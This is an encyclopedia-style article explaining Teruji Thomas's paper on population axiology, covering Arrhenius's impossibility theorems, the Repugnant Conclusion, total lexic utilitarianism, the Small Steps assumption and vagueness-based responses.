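# Teruji Thomas's "Some Possibilities in Population Axiology"

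## The problem of ranking populations and Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

*Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018) is a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, published in *Mind*. A population axiology ranks possible populations as better or worse, in this case by the welfare of the people in them. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius had developed six theorems that seem to show that no such ranking can satisfy all of our firm intuitions. Thomas argues that they do not show this, because some rely on a supposedly egalitarian condition that does not properly reflect egalitarian intuitions, and others on an assumption about the structure of welfare that needs its own argument. Thomas still thinks the theorems matter, because they show how hard it is to construct a satisfactory axiology.

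The paper began as the first chapter of Thomas's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016), written within a population ethics project at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Population ethics has its roots in practical decisions that may change how many people ever live, such as a couple's decision whether to have another child, a government's choice of climate policy or a charity's decision to pay for contraception. In *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, Hilary Greaves starts from cases like these and points out that a theory for a fixed set of people does not settle them.

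### The Repugnant Conclusion

The most obvious way to rank populations is total utilitarianism, on which the population with the higher total welfare is better. Suppose that a million people live at welfare level 100, which stands for a happy and fulfilling life. Their total is 100 million. A population in which everyone lives at level 1, where life is only just worth living, has a higher total once it has more than 100 million members, so it is better by this measure. Making the first group happier only increases the number of people needed at level 1. If the first group lived at level 10,000, their total would be 10 billion, and a little over 10 billion people at level 1 would have a higher total.

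Thomas calls the two kinds of life "blissful" and "drab". The general result is what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of blissful lives there is a better one consisting only of drab lives. Many people find this unacceptable. But Greaves qualifies the derivation, saying that it works at least if welfare is structured like the real numbers, where any positive amount, however small, exceeds any other amount if added to itself often enough. Much of Thomas's paper depends on what happens without that structure.

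### A framework with very little in it

Thomas assumes as little as possible so that advocates of different theories can share the theorems' setting. Thomas starts by comparing whole lives by how good they are for the people who live them. This comparison is a preorder, which means that every life is at least as good as itself, and that if one life is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Some pairs of lives may be incomparable. Equally good lives are at the same welfare level.

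A distribution is a finite, unordered list of welfare levels, possibly with repetitions. For example, (100, 100, 1) describes two people at level 100 and one at level 1, without identifying them. A population axiology consists of an ordered set of welfare levels, a preorder on the distributions, and labels for some of the levels. One level is neutral, and lives above it are worth living. Some of these higher levels are blissful and others drab. Thomas assumes that there is at least one blissful level, and that below any blissful level there are at least two drab ones, one lower than the other. The framework excludes infinite populations, which raise problems of their own.

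The framework is purely ordinal, so it records which lives are better than others but not by how much. When Thomas labels welfare levels with integers, level 10 is better than level 9 and level 9 is better than level 8, but the two gaps need not be equal. A total utilitarian can still add up the labels, but the sum is part of the utilitarian's rule for ranking distributions, because the framework has no notion of total welfare.

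Arrhenius's theorems are strong because they assume little about welfare. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, stresses that the contradiction requires only an ordering of lives, and that it remains even if we have complete information about everyone's welfare on a ratio scale, on which one life can be twice as good as another. Better measurement would therefore not remove the problem, but an unusual ordering of the welfare levels might, and the framework permits one.

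### Separability and the failure of the average view

An axiology is separable if people who would exist with the same welfare in either of two populations make no difference to which population is better. In the thesis, Thomas motivates separability with Parfit's thought that someone choosing between two futures can ignore distant aliens and the ancient Egyptians, since the choice doesn't affect how good or bad their lives are.

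Total utilitarianism is separable, since the unaffected people add the same amount to both sides. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, is not. Suppose we can create either 1,000 people with good lives at level 10 or one person with an appalling life at level −100. Taken alone, the first option has the higher average and is clearly better. But if we also count 1,000 ancient Egyptians who lived at level 100, the overall average is 55 with the good lives and about 99.8 with the appalling one. So on the average view, it is better to create the one person in agony, because of how well some Egyptians lived thousands of years ago. More generally, the view implies that adding people with negative welfare is sometimes better than adding people with positive welfare. Greaves calls this the Sadistic Conclusion, and Thomas thinks it looks fatal for the average view.

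Separability is nonetheless a strong condition, and some egalitarians reject it. If inequality is bad, it can matter who else exists. Newcomers who all live at level 5 are equal among themselves, but adding them creates inequality in a world where everyone else lives at level 8. Arrhenius does not use separability as a premise in any of the theorems, so egalitarians cannot avoid their conclusions just by rejecting separability.

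Other ways of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion also have problems. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up. With a critical level of 10, a life at level 5 contributes −5, so adding 21 such lives, all worth living, is worse than adding one life at level −90. A lower critical level makes such cases less extreme, but then a huge population only just above that level can be better than a blissful one, which is close to the conclusion the theory was meant to avoid. Ted Sider constructed a theory that gives the most weight to the best off. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, and adding lives worth living never makes things worse. But if one person is at level 100 and another at level 20, bringing both to 60 makes things worse. Sider offered the theory only as a counterexample, to show that the first two properties could be combined.

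### What an impossibility theorem claims

After enough failures of this sort, one may suspect that no acceptable population axiology exists. An impossibility theorem is an attempt to prove this. It lists adequacy conditions, which any acceptable axiology should meet, and shows that no axiology can meet them all, including any that nobody has thought of yet. Erik Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, judged Arrhenius's results to be the most impressive and important of this kind, partly because their conditions are more compelling than those in earlier work.

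A single example can refute a claim this general. If one explicit rule for ranking distributions meets every condition on the list, the conditions are consistent, even if the rule is false or unattractive. Greaves observes that total utilitarianism meets every condition in these theorems except those that rule out the Repugnant Conclusion or its close relatives, so the remaining conditions in each list are consistent. If a theorem's proof is valid, a rule that meets all the listed conditions must violate an unlisted assumption that the proof uses, so the example also shows where to look for that assumption. Thomas uses models in this way, and explicitly says in the thesis that the main one, total lexic utilitarianism, is included as an illustration and not as a view to defend.

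### The sixth theorem

Arrhenius's favoured result is the sixth theorem. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so Arrhenius replaced its avoidance with a demand that is harder to refuse. The theorem has five conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the second, then the first is better.
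- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight gain for one person does not have unlimited weight. There is some number of people such that raising all of them from very low positive welfare to very high welfare is at least as good as giving that one person the slight gain.
- Non-Elitism: raising enough worse-off people to a better-off person's new level can outweigh a small loss to that person.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
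- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population we start from, there is some group of excellent lives and some group of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

Weak Quality Addition is meant to rule out what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the better population contains people in misery as well as many people whose lives are barely worth living. Total utilitarianism also implies this conclusion. A thousand people at level 100 have a total welfare of 100,000, while a population of a thousand people at level −100 and 200,001 people at level 1 has a total of 100,001. One could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject this one, for instance by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

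The proof is a long chain of comparisons. Thomas's April 2016 note, *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a much shorter version. It starts with some drab lives and a group of excellent ones. Repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority shows that it is no worse if some of the drab lives become abominable, provided that enough of the others become excellent. Weak Non-Sadism then allows a large number of barely positive lives to replace the abominable ones. Repeated use of Non-Elitism brings everybody to the same drab level, and Egalitarian Dominance implies that raising them all slightly is better still. So adding enough drab lives to the original drab group is better than adding the excellent ones. One more use of General Non-Extreme Priority brings in the people in misery.

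Thomas found a mistake in the proof while reconstructing it. In Arrhenius's wording of Weak Quality Addition, the terrible level and the number of terrible lives may depend on the starting population. One lemma takes a comparison that holds for a given starting population and adds the same group of excellent lives to both sides. Separability would justify this step, but it is not a premise. Reapplying the condition to the enlarged population does not work either, because the size of the added group already depends on how many terrible lives there are and how bad they are. The proof can be repaired by strengthening the condition slightly, so that the same terrible level and number of terrible lives work for every starting population. Thomas expects this change to add no controversy, and it does not affect the paper's argument.

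Arrhenius concludes from the theorem that at least one of our considered beliefs is false and that, it seems, no moral theory can be justified. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels suggest avoiding this conclusion by denying that "better than" is transitive. Arrhenius replies that one can restate the theorems in terms of what a person ought to choose, without assuming transitivity, and that they then lead to a situation in which every available action is wrong.

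### Two strategies

Thomas sorts the six proofs by two devices. One goes from blissful lives to drab ones through a series of small decreases in welfare, each of which seems acceptable. The other is the Inequality Aversion Condition, on which any loss to the better off can be outweighed by raising enough worse-off people to the same final level.

| Theorem | What the other conditions lead to | Small decreases | Inequality Aversion Condition |
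|---|---|---|---|
| First | Repugnant Conclusion | Yes | Not used |
| Second | Repugnant Conclusion | No | Premise |
| Third | Repugnant Conclusion, with an unaffected background population | No | Premise |
| Fourth | Same as the third | Yes | Lemma |
| Fifth | Very Repugnant Conclusion | Yes | Lemma |
| Sixth | Very Repugnant Conclusion, with an unaffected background population | Yes | Lemma |

In the fourth, fifth and sixth theorems, Arrhenius derives a slightly more general form of the Inequality Aversion Condition from a version of Non-Elitism by adding up many small losses into a large one. This derivation assumes that finitely many small decreases can bring any blissful level down to any lower drab level, which Thomas calls Small Steps. Without this assumption, these three proofs fail, and so does the proof of the first theorem. The second and third theorems do not need Small Steps,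 but they take the Inequality Aversion Condition as a premise, so the question is whether it is compelling in its own right. Elliott Thornley, in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, agrees that denying the assumption about small steps makes room for a theory that meets all the compelling conditions, but rebuilds the theorems for choices under risk.

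The paper does not cover every theory that might survive the impossibility theorems. In the introduction to the thesis, Thomas says that a more complete map of these theories, given a vagueness-based response to the theorems, had to wait for another occasion. The thesis instead uses toy models to show how such a response works and that it is consistent. Thomas did not find these models very promising in themselves, and wrote that "some pessimism is still warranted".

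## A model in which one part of welfare always takes priority

Thomas constructs an axiology called total lexic utilitarianism to show that four of Arrhenius's six proofs require Small Steps. In this axiology, no finite series of small decreases leads from a blissful welfare level to a drab one, and the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow.

Each welfare level in the model is a pair of integers. Informally, the first number is the amount of "love" in a life and the second is the amount of "money", and a little love outweighs any amount of money. Level (a₁, a₂) is at least as good as (b₁, b₂) if a₁ > b₁, or if a₁ = b₁ and a₂ ≥ b₂. The neutral level is (0, 0). Thomas stipulates that (1, 0) is blissful, and that the drab levels are those with no love and a positive amount of money, such as (0, 1) and (0, 5).

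To rank populations, we add up love and money separately across people and compare the totals in the same order, love first. A thousand lives at (1, 0) total (1,000, 0). A million lives at (0, 5) total (0, 5,000,000), and adding more of them increases only the money. So the thousand lives are better than any number of lives at (0, 5), and the Repugnant Conclusion is false in this model. The model is still separable, because unaffected people add the same pair to both totals.

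Similar views had appeared before. In *Parfit's Puzzle*, Kitcher (2000) proved an impossibility theorem that moves from the best lives to barely good ones through trivial losses, such as a cough at a symphony. Kitcher then questioned whether such losses could add up to so much, and suggested representing a life by a pair of numbers, the first for important things such as relationships and achievements and the second for trivia. In the simplest version, the first number is either 1 or −1. A life that goes well only in trivial ways has −1, so adding it makes any world worse, whereas in Thomas's model adding a drab life is an improvement. Kitcher conceded that the proposal "may just be a formal solution". Carlson developed a view almost identical to total lexic utilitarianism, and had nearly completed a draft when he received Thomas's unpublished paper. Carlson calls the view non-Archimedean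 totalism, because small amounts of welfare need not add up to large ones, as they do with real numbers (the Archimedean property). Thornley calls it Lexical Totalism.

### Whether a life at (1, 0) is barely worth living

One might object that a life with the smallest possible amount of love is hardly better than a life with none. If so, a life at (1, 0) is barely worth living, and the model still implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, because it ranks 100,001 people at (1, 0) above 1,000 people at (100, 0).

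Thomas replies that love and money are only an illustration, and that the axiology itself contains only the order of the levels. In that order, (1, 0) is far from neutral, because the infinitely many levels (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) and so on lie between them, and levels such as (1, −2) and (1, −1) lie above all of those but still below (1, 0). We can place all the levels on a single scale of real numbers by assigning the number πa₁ + arctan a₂ to the level (a₁, a₂). The arctangent lies strictly between −π/2 and π/2, so the levels with no love fit in that range, the levels with one unit of love fit between π/2 and 3π/2, and no two groups overlap. The archived text of the thesis has 2 in place of π, which does not preserve the order. With 2, (0, 100) gets about 1.56 and (1, −100) gets about 0.44, although (1, −100) is the better life. With π, (1, −100) gets about 1.58.

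These numbers only rank lives, and adding them up across people would produce a different axiology. A life at (0, 1) gets about 0.79, so five such lives would total about 3.93, more than the 3.14 for one life at (1, 0).

The reply shows that (1, 0) can stand for a very good life, but not that any plausible account of welfare would assign (1, 0) to such a life. If the important goods can come in tiny amounts, a vast population that barely has them will be better than a smaller one that has them in abundance. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, holds that some theories of welfare can avoid this. The most important good may be all-or-nothing, such as being autonomous enough. Or the first number may measure a combination of goods, such as close relationships, an appreciation of beauty and the chance to accomplish something, so that a life with even a little of the combination is quite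 good. A hedonist who gives no pleasure or pain priority over others can't give either answer.

The structure does fit some common judgements about single lives. Thornley uses Roger Crisp's story of a soul who can have either the life of the composer Haydn or the life of an oyster, which is mildly pleasant and lasts as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day improves the oyster's life by the same amount, but that no number of days makes it as good as Haydn's. Pairs of numbers can represent both judgements together.

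### Small decreases that never reach a drab life

Arrhenius's first theorem uses the Quantity Condition, under which enough extra people can always make up for a small drop in welfare. In Thomas's simplified version, if a and b are positive welfare levels, with b slightly lower than a, then for any distribution at level a there is a larger and better one at level b.

Suppose that 1,000 people live at level 100, which is blissful, and that neighbouring integer levels differ only slightly. The Quantity Condition implies that some larger population at level 99 is better. On the ordinary total view, 1,011 people would be enough, since their total of 100,089 exceeds 100,000. Some even larger population at level 98 is better still, and so on. After 99 steps everyone is at level 1, and since "better than" is transitive, this population is better than the original thousand. The same argument works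 from any blissful population, so the Repugnant Conclusion follows. Small Steps guarantees that the series reaches a drab level after finitely many decreases.

In total lexic utilitarianism, Thomas counts a difference as small if and only if the two levels contain the same amount of love. The Quantity Condition then holds. If 1,000 people at (1, 50) drop to (1, −50), adding one person at the lower level makes up for the loss, because 1,001 people have more love in total than 1,000. Where there is no love, the population with more money in total is better. For example, 1,251 people at (0, 4) have a total of (0, 5,004), which is better than the total of (0, 5,000) for 1,000 people at (0, 5). But no series of small decreases leads from (1, 0) to a drab level. We can go down to (1, −1) or even (1, −1,000,000), and these levels are still better than every drab level. A stricter standard would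 do no harm if it seems odd to call a loss of a million units of money small, since the Quantity Condition would then apply to fewer cases and be easier to satisfy.

So the model meets the Quantity Condition and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, and it fails only Small Steps. Carlson verifies that it also meets each of the listed conditions of the fourth, fifth and sixth theorems. General Non-Extreme Priority holds because raising one person from a drab level to a blissful one adds love, which outweighs any slight gain for somebody else. Weak Quality Addition holds because excellent lives add love and terrible ones subtract it, however many drab lives come with them.

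Thomas also doubts that our intuitions fully support the Quantity Condition, which applies the same standard of smallness to populations of every size. The intuition may only be that enough extra people can make up for a sufficiently small drop in welfare, where how small depends on the size of the original population. This weaker claim is the Tradeoff Condition. A rule from the economist Yew-Kwan Ng satisfies both it and Small Steps, and still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. In one version, n people with average welfare a have a score of (1 − 0.99ⁿ)a. A thousand people at level 100 score about 99.996, and any population at level 99 scores less than 99, so extra people cannot make up for a drop of a whole level. They can make up for a drop to 99.999, where 1,100 people score about 99.997. Ng's rule has the drawback of not being separable, but Thomas does not think that its failure to meet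 the Quantity Condition is a compelling objection, given that it meets the Tradeoff Condition.

### Discreteness and Denseness

Arrhenius relies on Discreteness, the view that there are only finitely many welfare levels between any two, rather than stating Small Steps as a premise. Given Discreteness, we can go from one level to another through a finite series of neighbours, and the difference between neighbours is presumably small. Arrhenius takes the alternative to be Denseness, the view that there is always another level between any two. He finds it improbable that we could distinguish between lives so finely, even in principle.

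Total lexic utilitarianism satisfies neither Discreteness nor Denseness. Discreteness fails because there are infinitely many levels between (0, 0) and (1, 0), and Denseness fails because there are none between (0, 5) and (0, 6). As Carlson points out, Arrhenius's doubt about fine distinctions supports at most the claim that every level has a next higher and a next lower level, which is true in the model.

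Arrhenius also argues that, even if welfare levels are dense, we could select a discrete set of them with small gaps and run the proofs on that set. Thomas replies that this is little more than Small Steps restated. Carlson gives a counterexample in which the levels are ordered like the real numbers below 0 together with those above 10, and a difference of 10 or more is not slight. There is another level between any two of these, but any series that goes from one side to the other must include a step that is not slight.

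Small Steps may still be true, and Thomas accepts that there are arguments for it. But denying it would perhaps be surprising, not repugnant in the way that denying the other conditions is supposed to be.

### The Inequality Aversion Condition

The second and third theorems use a different premise, the Inequality Aversion Condition. Suppose that level a is higher than level z, and z is higher than level b. According to the condition, for any population at level a, there is some number of people at level b such that bringing everyone in both groups to level z is an improvement.

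The simplified second theorem combines this with the Mere Addition Principle, on which adding lives worth living, with everyone else unaffected, does not make a population worse. Start with 1,000 people at the blissful level 100 and add a large number of people at level 1, which is drab. By the Mere Addition Principle, the result is at least as good as before. Now bring everyone to level 2, which is also drab. By the Inequality Aversion Condition this is better, provided that we added enough people. So a population of drab lives is better than the original thousand, and the argument did not use Small Steps. (Arrhenius's own version replaces the Mere Addition Principle with a weaker one, in which the people who already exist also become better off.)

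Total lexic utilitarianism satisfies the Mere Addition Principle but not the Inequality Aversion Condition. If 1,000 people fall from (1, 0) to (0, 2) while others rise from (0, 1) to (0, 2), the total amount of love falls from 1,000 to zero, so the change is for the worse however many others benefit. Thomas thinks this may well be right, since it is far from clear that barely perceptible benefits, even to a vast number of people, could make up for the loss of all real joy in the world. In Carlson's version of the case, the two lower levels differ by one second of mild pleasure. The condition then implies that, in a large enough population, giving everyone the extra second is at least as good as raising a great number of people to the highest level we can imagine.

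Ordinary total utilitarianism satisfies the condition, yet it seems to be as indifferent to inequality as this model, which violates it. On both theories, an extra unit of welfare improves the population by the same amount whether it goes to someone well off, someone badly off or a new person. The two theories must therefore differ over something other than equality, although the condition's name suggests that anyone who rejects it must be indifferent to inequality. Carlson, crediting Thomas, draws the same conclusion and calls the name a misnomer.

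Thomas goes further and argues that in a purely ordinal framework it makes no sense to ask whether total utilitarianism is egalitarian. The answer depends on how much better each level is than the one below it, which the framework leaves out. Suppose that the real welfare of a life labelled n is n². One person is at label 5, with a welfare of 25, and another is at label 0. Moving 9 units of welfare to the worse-off person leaves the two with 16 and 9, at labels 4 and 3. The sum of the labels rises from 5 to 7, so a total utilitarian who adds up labels favours the transfer. If each label were instead one real unit above the last, transfers would not change the sum, and the total utilitarian would be indifferent to them.

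### Adding up welfare on different scales

The condition might still follow from a more compelling principle. Arrhenius, following Ng, derives it from the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle, under which a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower total welfare. This principle is hard to reject, since the first population has both more equality and more total welfare.

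Suppose that m people are at level a and n people are at the lower level b, and we bring all of them to z. The total increases if n(z − b) > m(a − z). If 1,000 people fall from 100 to 2, they lose 98,000 between them, so the total increases if more than 98,000 people rise from 1 to 2. The Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle then implies that the change is an improvement. Some n is always large enough if welfare levels are real numbers, but not always if they are pairs. Suppose that m is still 1,000, a is (1, 0), z is (0, 2) and b is (0, 1). The gain is (0, n) and the loss is (1,000, −2,000), which is larger for every n because the first component takes priority. Total lexic utilitarianism therefore satisfies the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle when totals are pairs, but violates the Inequality Aversion Condition.

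So the derivation works only if welfare totals are real numbers. The usual argument that they are relies on the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Thomas notes that these axioms are open to dispute and go far beyond the framework of the theorems. Even if we could measure welfare in real numbers, we would need a reason to think that the total matters. Thomas compares this to adding up the weights of the coins in a pile. We can't learn much from the total weight about what the pile is worth, even if heavier coins are always worth more.

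On the arctangent scale, 1,000 people who fall from (1, 0) to (0, 2) together lose about 2,034 units, and 10,000 people who rise from (0, 1) to (0, 2) together gain about 3,218. If total welfare is the sum of these numbers, the change is better according to the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle, and total lexic utilitarianism violates that principle. Whether the model satisfies the principle therefore depends on which totals we use.

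In the thesis, Thomas calls versions of the principle based on different scales contradictory. As stated, they have different requirements but don't contradict each other. For example, we could rank populations of the same size by their worst-off member. If a perfectly equal population has a higher total on some scale than an unequal one, everyone in it must be better off than the worst-off person in the unequal one. So this ranking satisfies the principle on every scale that gives better lives higher numbers. Thomas's objection doesn't depend on a contradiction, because we would still need to know which version is supposed to be compelling, and why.

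Another doubt, independent of measurement, concerns the principle's assumption that nothing else matters once equality and the total favour the same population. The number of people with lives above some level of sufficiency might also matter. In the second theorem, the unequal population contains many excellent lives and the equal one contains none, and someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion may think that the equal population is not better for exactly this reason.

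### The argument from Non-Elitism

Arrhenius's preferred argument for the Inequality Aversion Condition starts from the Non-Elitism Condition. Under this condition, if welfare level a is slightly better than z, and z is better than b, then for some number n, lowering one person from a to z while raising n others from b to z is an improvement. Thomas agrees that the condition sounds compelling.

Suppose that one person is at level 100 and many others are at level 1. Non-Elitism allows us to lower that person to 99 if we raise enough of the others to 99. We then lower each person at 99 to 98 in the same way, raising more people from level 1 each time, and continue until everyone is at level 2. The number of people involved grows very quickly but stays finite, because there are only finitely many levels. The argument works for any number of people at the top, so it leads to the Inequality Aversion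 Condition.

But the argument needs Small Steps. Without it, a theory can accept Non-Elitism without accepting the conclusion. In total lexic utilitarianism, a fall from (1, 50) to (1, 40) is small. If the others start at (1, 39), each gains one unit of money by rising to (1, 40), so 11 of them make up for the loss of 10. If they start at (0, 39), raising just one of them adds a whole unit of love. Non-Elitism therefore holds in the model, but applying it repeatedly never takes anyone from (1, 0) down to a drab level.

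### Lexical views and critical levels

There is a reason to choose a lexical model. Thomas observes in a footnote that any separable axiology that ranks one-person populations in the same way as lives can represent a population's value as the total of its members' welfare, though the quantities need not be real numbers. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, such a view must either be lexical, with some positive quantity that no multiple of some smaller positive quantity exceeds, or use a critical level, so that neutral lives do not contribute zero.

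Total lexic utilitarianism implies that a single life at (1, 0) is better than any number of drab lives, which Nebel finds implausibly extreme. A more moderate view is that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones, but one excellent life is not better than a million mediocre ones. If all populations are comparable, a million mediocre lives are then at least as good as one excellent life. By separability, we can replace the excellent lives one at a time, with a million mediocre lives for each, and never make things worse. After ten billion replacements, we have 10¹⁶ mediocre lives that are at least as good as the ten billion excellent ones, which contradicts the moderate view. Nebel responded by giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable, but has since come to seriously doubt whether incommensurability is possible.

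As noted earlier, a critical level has the drawback that adding lives worth living can be worse than adding a life of misery. Thornley states this in general terms in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*: for any population of awful lives, some much larger population of lives worth living is worse.

Some philosophers replace the critical level with a range, and hold that adding a life within it makes a population neither better, worse, nor equally good. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley objects that lives with nothing good or bad in them can then cancel out the value of other lives. In the usual version, a change is an improvement only if it is an improvement on every critical level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 10, adding one person at level 100 is an improvement. Adding that person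 along with ten people whose lives are blank is not, because with a critical level of 10 the happy life counts as 90 and the blank lives together count as −100.

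## If welfare does change by small steps

Total lexic utilitarianism escapes four of Arrhenius's theorems by giving up Small Steps. Thomas would be uncomfortable if the prospects of population ethics depended on Small Steps being false. Many quantities are structured like the integers or the real numbers, and if welfare is too, Small Steps holds. There are also direct arguments for Small Steps.

### Arguments from pleasure and pain

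Thomas's argument assumes, for simplicity, that only pleasure and pain affect how good a life is. Suppose a blissful life is 100 years of intense pleasure followed by one minute without pleasure or pain. A drab life is one minute of the same pleasure followed by 100 years without pleasure or pain. We can turn the drab life into the blissful one by lengthening the pleasure one millisecond at a time. This takes about 3.2 trillion steps, a finite number, and each extra millisecond of pleasure surely makes only a small difference to how good the life is.

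A defender of total lexic utilitarianism would have to say that one of these milliseconds takes a life from having no love to having some. The formal model allows this, but a hedonist has no obvious reason to treat that millisecond differently from the one before it. Carlson adds that Arrhenius's proofs require the small differences to be roughly equal, since a condition about slight losses is not compelling if some of the losses are much greater than others. Milliseconds of equally intense pleasure seem to meet this requirement.

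Tomi Francis gives an argument that does not depend on hedonism in *Repugnance without Mere Addition* (listed on PhilPeople as forthcoming in *Economics and Philosophy*). Any life, however good, can be made slightly worse by adding a second of pain or making an existing second slightly more painful. Enough of these changes produce a very long life of constant agony, and any finite life is better than a long enough life of agony. So, for any two lives, a finite series of small decreases leads from the first to a life worse than the second. Francis concludes that welfare satisfies Finite Fine-Grainedness, the version of Small Steps that covers any two welfare levels, not only blissful and drab ones.

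### Goods that might leave a gap

Carlson replies that a little more pain might cause a sharp drop in welfare, because of a threshold or an effect on the life as a whole. Francis considers two ways this could happen. Severe pain may leave no room for goods such as friendship or knowledge, so the second of pain that eliminates such a good does far more harm than the others. Or the badness of pain may grow faster than its length and intensity. Francis doubts that either would produce a sharp drop. If agony makes it impossible to enjoy a friendship, slightly milder agony makes it almost impossible, so most of the good is already lost. And the badness of pain can grow quickly without jumping. It is implausible that 64 seconds of pain at intensity 64 are twice as bad as 63 seconds at intensity 63.

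Nebel suggests that the most important goods, such as autonomy, may be all or nothing. Nebel finds a similar structure in Amartya Sen's account of a good life, which emphasises what people are able to do and be, such as taking part in public life. If having or lacking such an ability matters most, a slight change in someone's circumstances can make a large difference to their welfare.

Baker (2025), in *Theravāda Buddhism, Finite Fine-grainedness, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, is not convinced that familiar goods work like this. Relationships range fairly smoothly from total indifference to perfect friendship, with gradually more affection, intimacy, trust and commitment. Even if an acquaintance becomes a friend at some definite point, the relationships just below that point are also pleasant and valuable, so falling just short of friendship is not much of a loss.

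Baker argues that a good must have unusual properties to refute Finite Fine-Grainedness. Even if people acquire the good suddenly, another series of lives might connect the same two welfare levels smoothly. So the good also has to withstand the argument from pain and a similar argument in which we shorten an excellent life bit by bit. Baker's candidate is awakening, the final goal of Theravāda Buddhist practice. On Baker's reading, pain makes a life worse only through the person's aversion to it. Awakened people have no aversion, so added pain does not make their lives worse. We can still shorten a century of awakening to a single moment, but if awakening is the highest good, even this moment may be far better than any length of time in the stage just below it.

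This would leave a gap at the top of the scale. Lives without awakening can still get worse one second of suffering at a time, so the theorems apply again to excellent lives just below the gap. Baker finds no gap among bad lives either, and is unsure whether awakening of this kind is possible for human beings. Baker also quotes Thomas's published paper, in which Thomas is "not . . . optimistic" about denying the assumption. These doubts are a reason to ask what a theory can do if Small Steps is true.

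### Ng's Theory X′

Given Small Steps, any theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must violate the Quantity Condition, at least if "better than" is transitive. Ng's Theory X′ violates it but satisfies the weaker Tradeoff Condition. It gives n people with average welfare a the score (1 − 0.99ⁿ)a, which is close to one hundredth of total welfare when n is small and close to average welfare when n is large.

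A hundred people at level 100 score about 63.4. A large enough population at level 64 scores more, so extra people can make up for a drop of 36 levels. With 458 people at level 100, the score is just under 99, and 1,070 people at level 99 are better. But 459 people at level 100 score about 99.008, which no population at level 99 can reach. With 459 or more people at level 100, extra people can't make up for a drop of even one level.

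The same thing happens with any smaller drop once the original population is large enough, so the Quantity Condition fails however strictly we define "small". Under the Tradeoff Condition, the permitted drop can shrink as the population grows, so a series of such exchanges can go on forever without reaching a drab level. For example, a series that starts with three people at level 100 can't reach level 2, because those three people score 2.97, each exchange raises the score, and a population at level 2 always scores less than 2.

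The theory has serious problems elsewhere. It violates the Mere Addition Principle, since adding a thousand people at level 1 to a thousand at level 100 lowers the score from almost 100 to about 50.5. It also violates separability. If no one else exists, two people at level 8 are better than one person at level 10, with a score of 0.16 against 0.1. But if a thousand people at level 100 also exist, adding the one person is better, with a score of 99.91 against 99.81. With the same thousand people in the background, adding one person at level −100 is better than adding ten people at level 50.

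Variable-value views are theories on which the value of an extra life depends on how many others there are. Spears and Stefánsson (2024) examined two leading views of this kind in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*. They assumed a very weak instance of Mere Addition and plausible figures for the size and welfare of the world's population over all time. On these assumptions, both views come close to total utilitarianism, and their implications should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects total utilitarianism only because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

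### A vague level of sufficiency

Thomas's second model satisfies both separability and Small Steps. Welfare levels are integers, with 0 neutral, 1 and 2 drab, and 100 blissful, and neighbouring levels differ only slightly. Lives above some level of sufficiency S are very good, and lives below −S are very bad. We rank populations by the number of very good lives minus the number of very bad ones, and break ties by total welfare. If S lies between 2 and 100, a thousand people at level 100 are better than any number of people at level 2.

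Suppose first that S is exactly 50. A thousand people at level 51 all have very good lives, and people at level 50 do not, so no population at level 50 is better. The Quantity Condition therefore fails for this pair of levels, but it holds for every other pair of neighbouring positive levels. For example, 1,001 people at level 69 are better than 1,000 people at level 70, because all these lives are very good and there is one more of them.

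Suppose it is vague where sufficiency begins, and S could be any whole number from 40 to 60. The step from 51 to 50 is a problem only if S is 50. For the other 20 values, 1,021 people at level 50 are better than 1,000 people at level 51, because the larger group has more very good lives if S is below 50 and a higher total (51,050 against 51,000) if S is above 50. The same is true of every other step, so each instance of the Quantity Condition fails for at most one value of S. If a claim is determinately true only when it is true for every value of S, and determinately false only when it is false for every value, then no instance of the condition is determinately false. Yet for every value of S, some instance fails, which is enough to prevent a series of small steps from leading to the Repugnant Conclusion.

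Thomas compares this to the sorites paradox. It seems impossible that one tree is tall and another, less than a millimetre shorter, is not. But if we apply this principle often enough, starting from a tall tree, we have to conclude that every tree is tall. On theories of vagueness that keep classical logic, the principle must fail somewhere, although there is no height at which it determinately fails. These theories can explain why the principle seems compelling, because each of its instances is at least close to determinately true. Thomas suggests that the Quantity and Non-Elitism Conditions may seem compelling for the same reason.

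One might object that "better than" is a comparison, like "taller than", and that vagueness about who is tall does not make it vague who is taller. Thomas replies that some comparisons are vague too. It can be unclear which of two heads is hairier when one has more hairs and the other has longer hairs. Similarly, many things can make one population better than another, and it may be unclear how to weigh them. Thomas does not claim that every argument built from many similar steps is a sorites argument. A proof by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n² has the same form and is sound, but arithmetic is not vague in this way and nobody finds the result repugnant.

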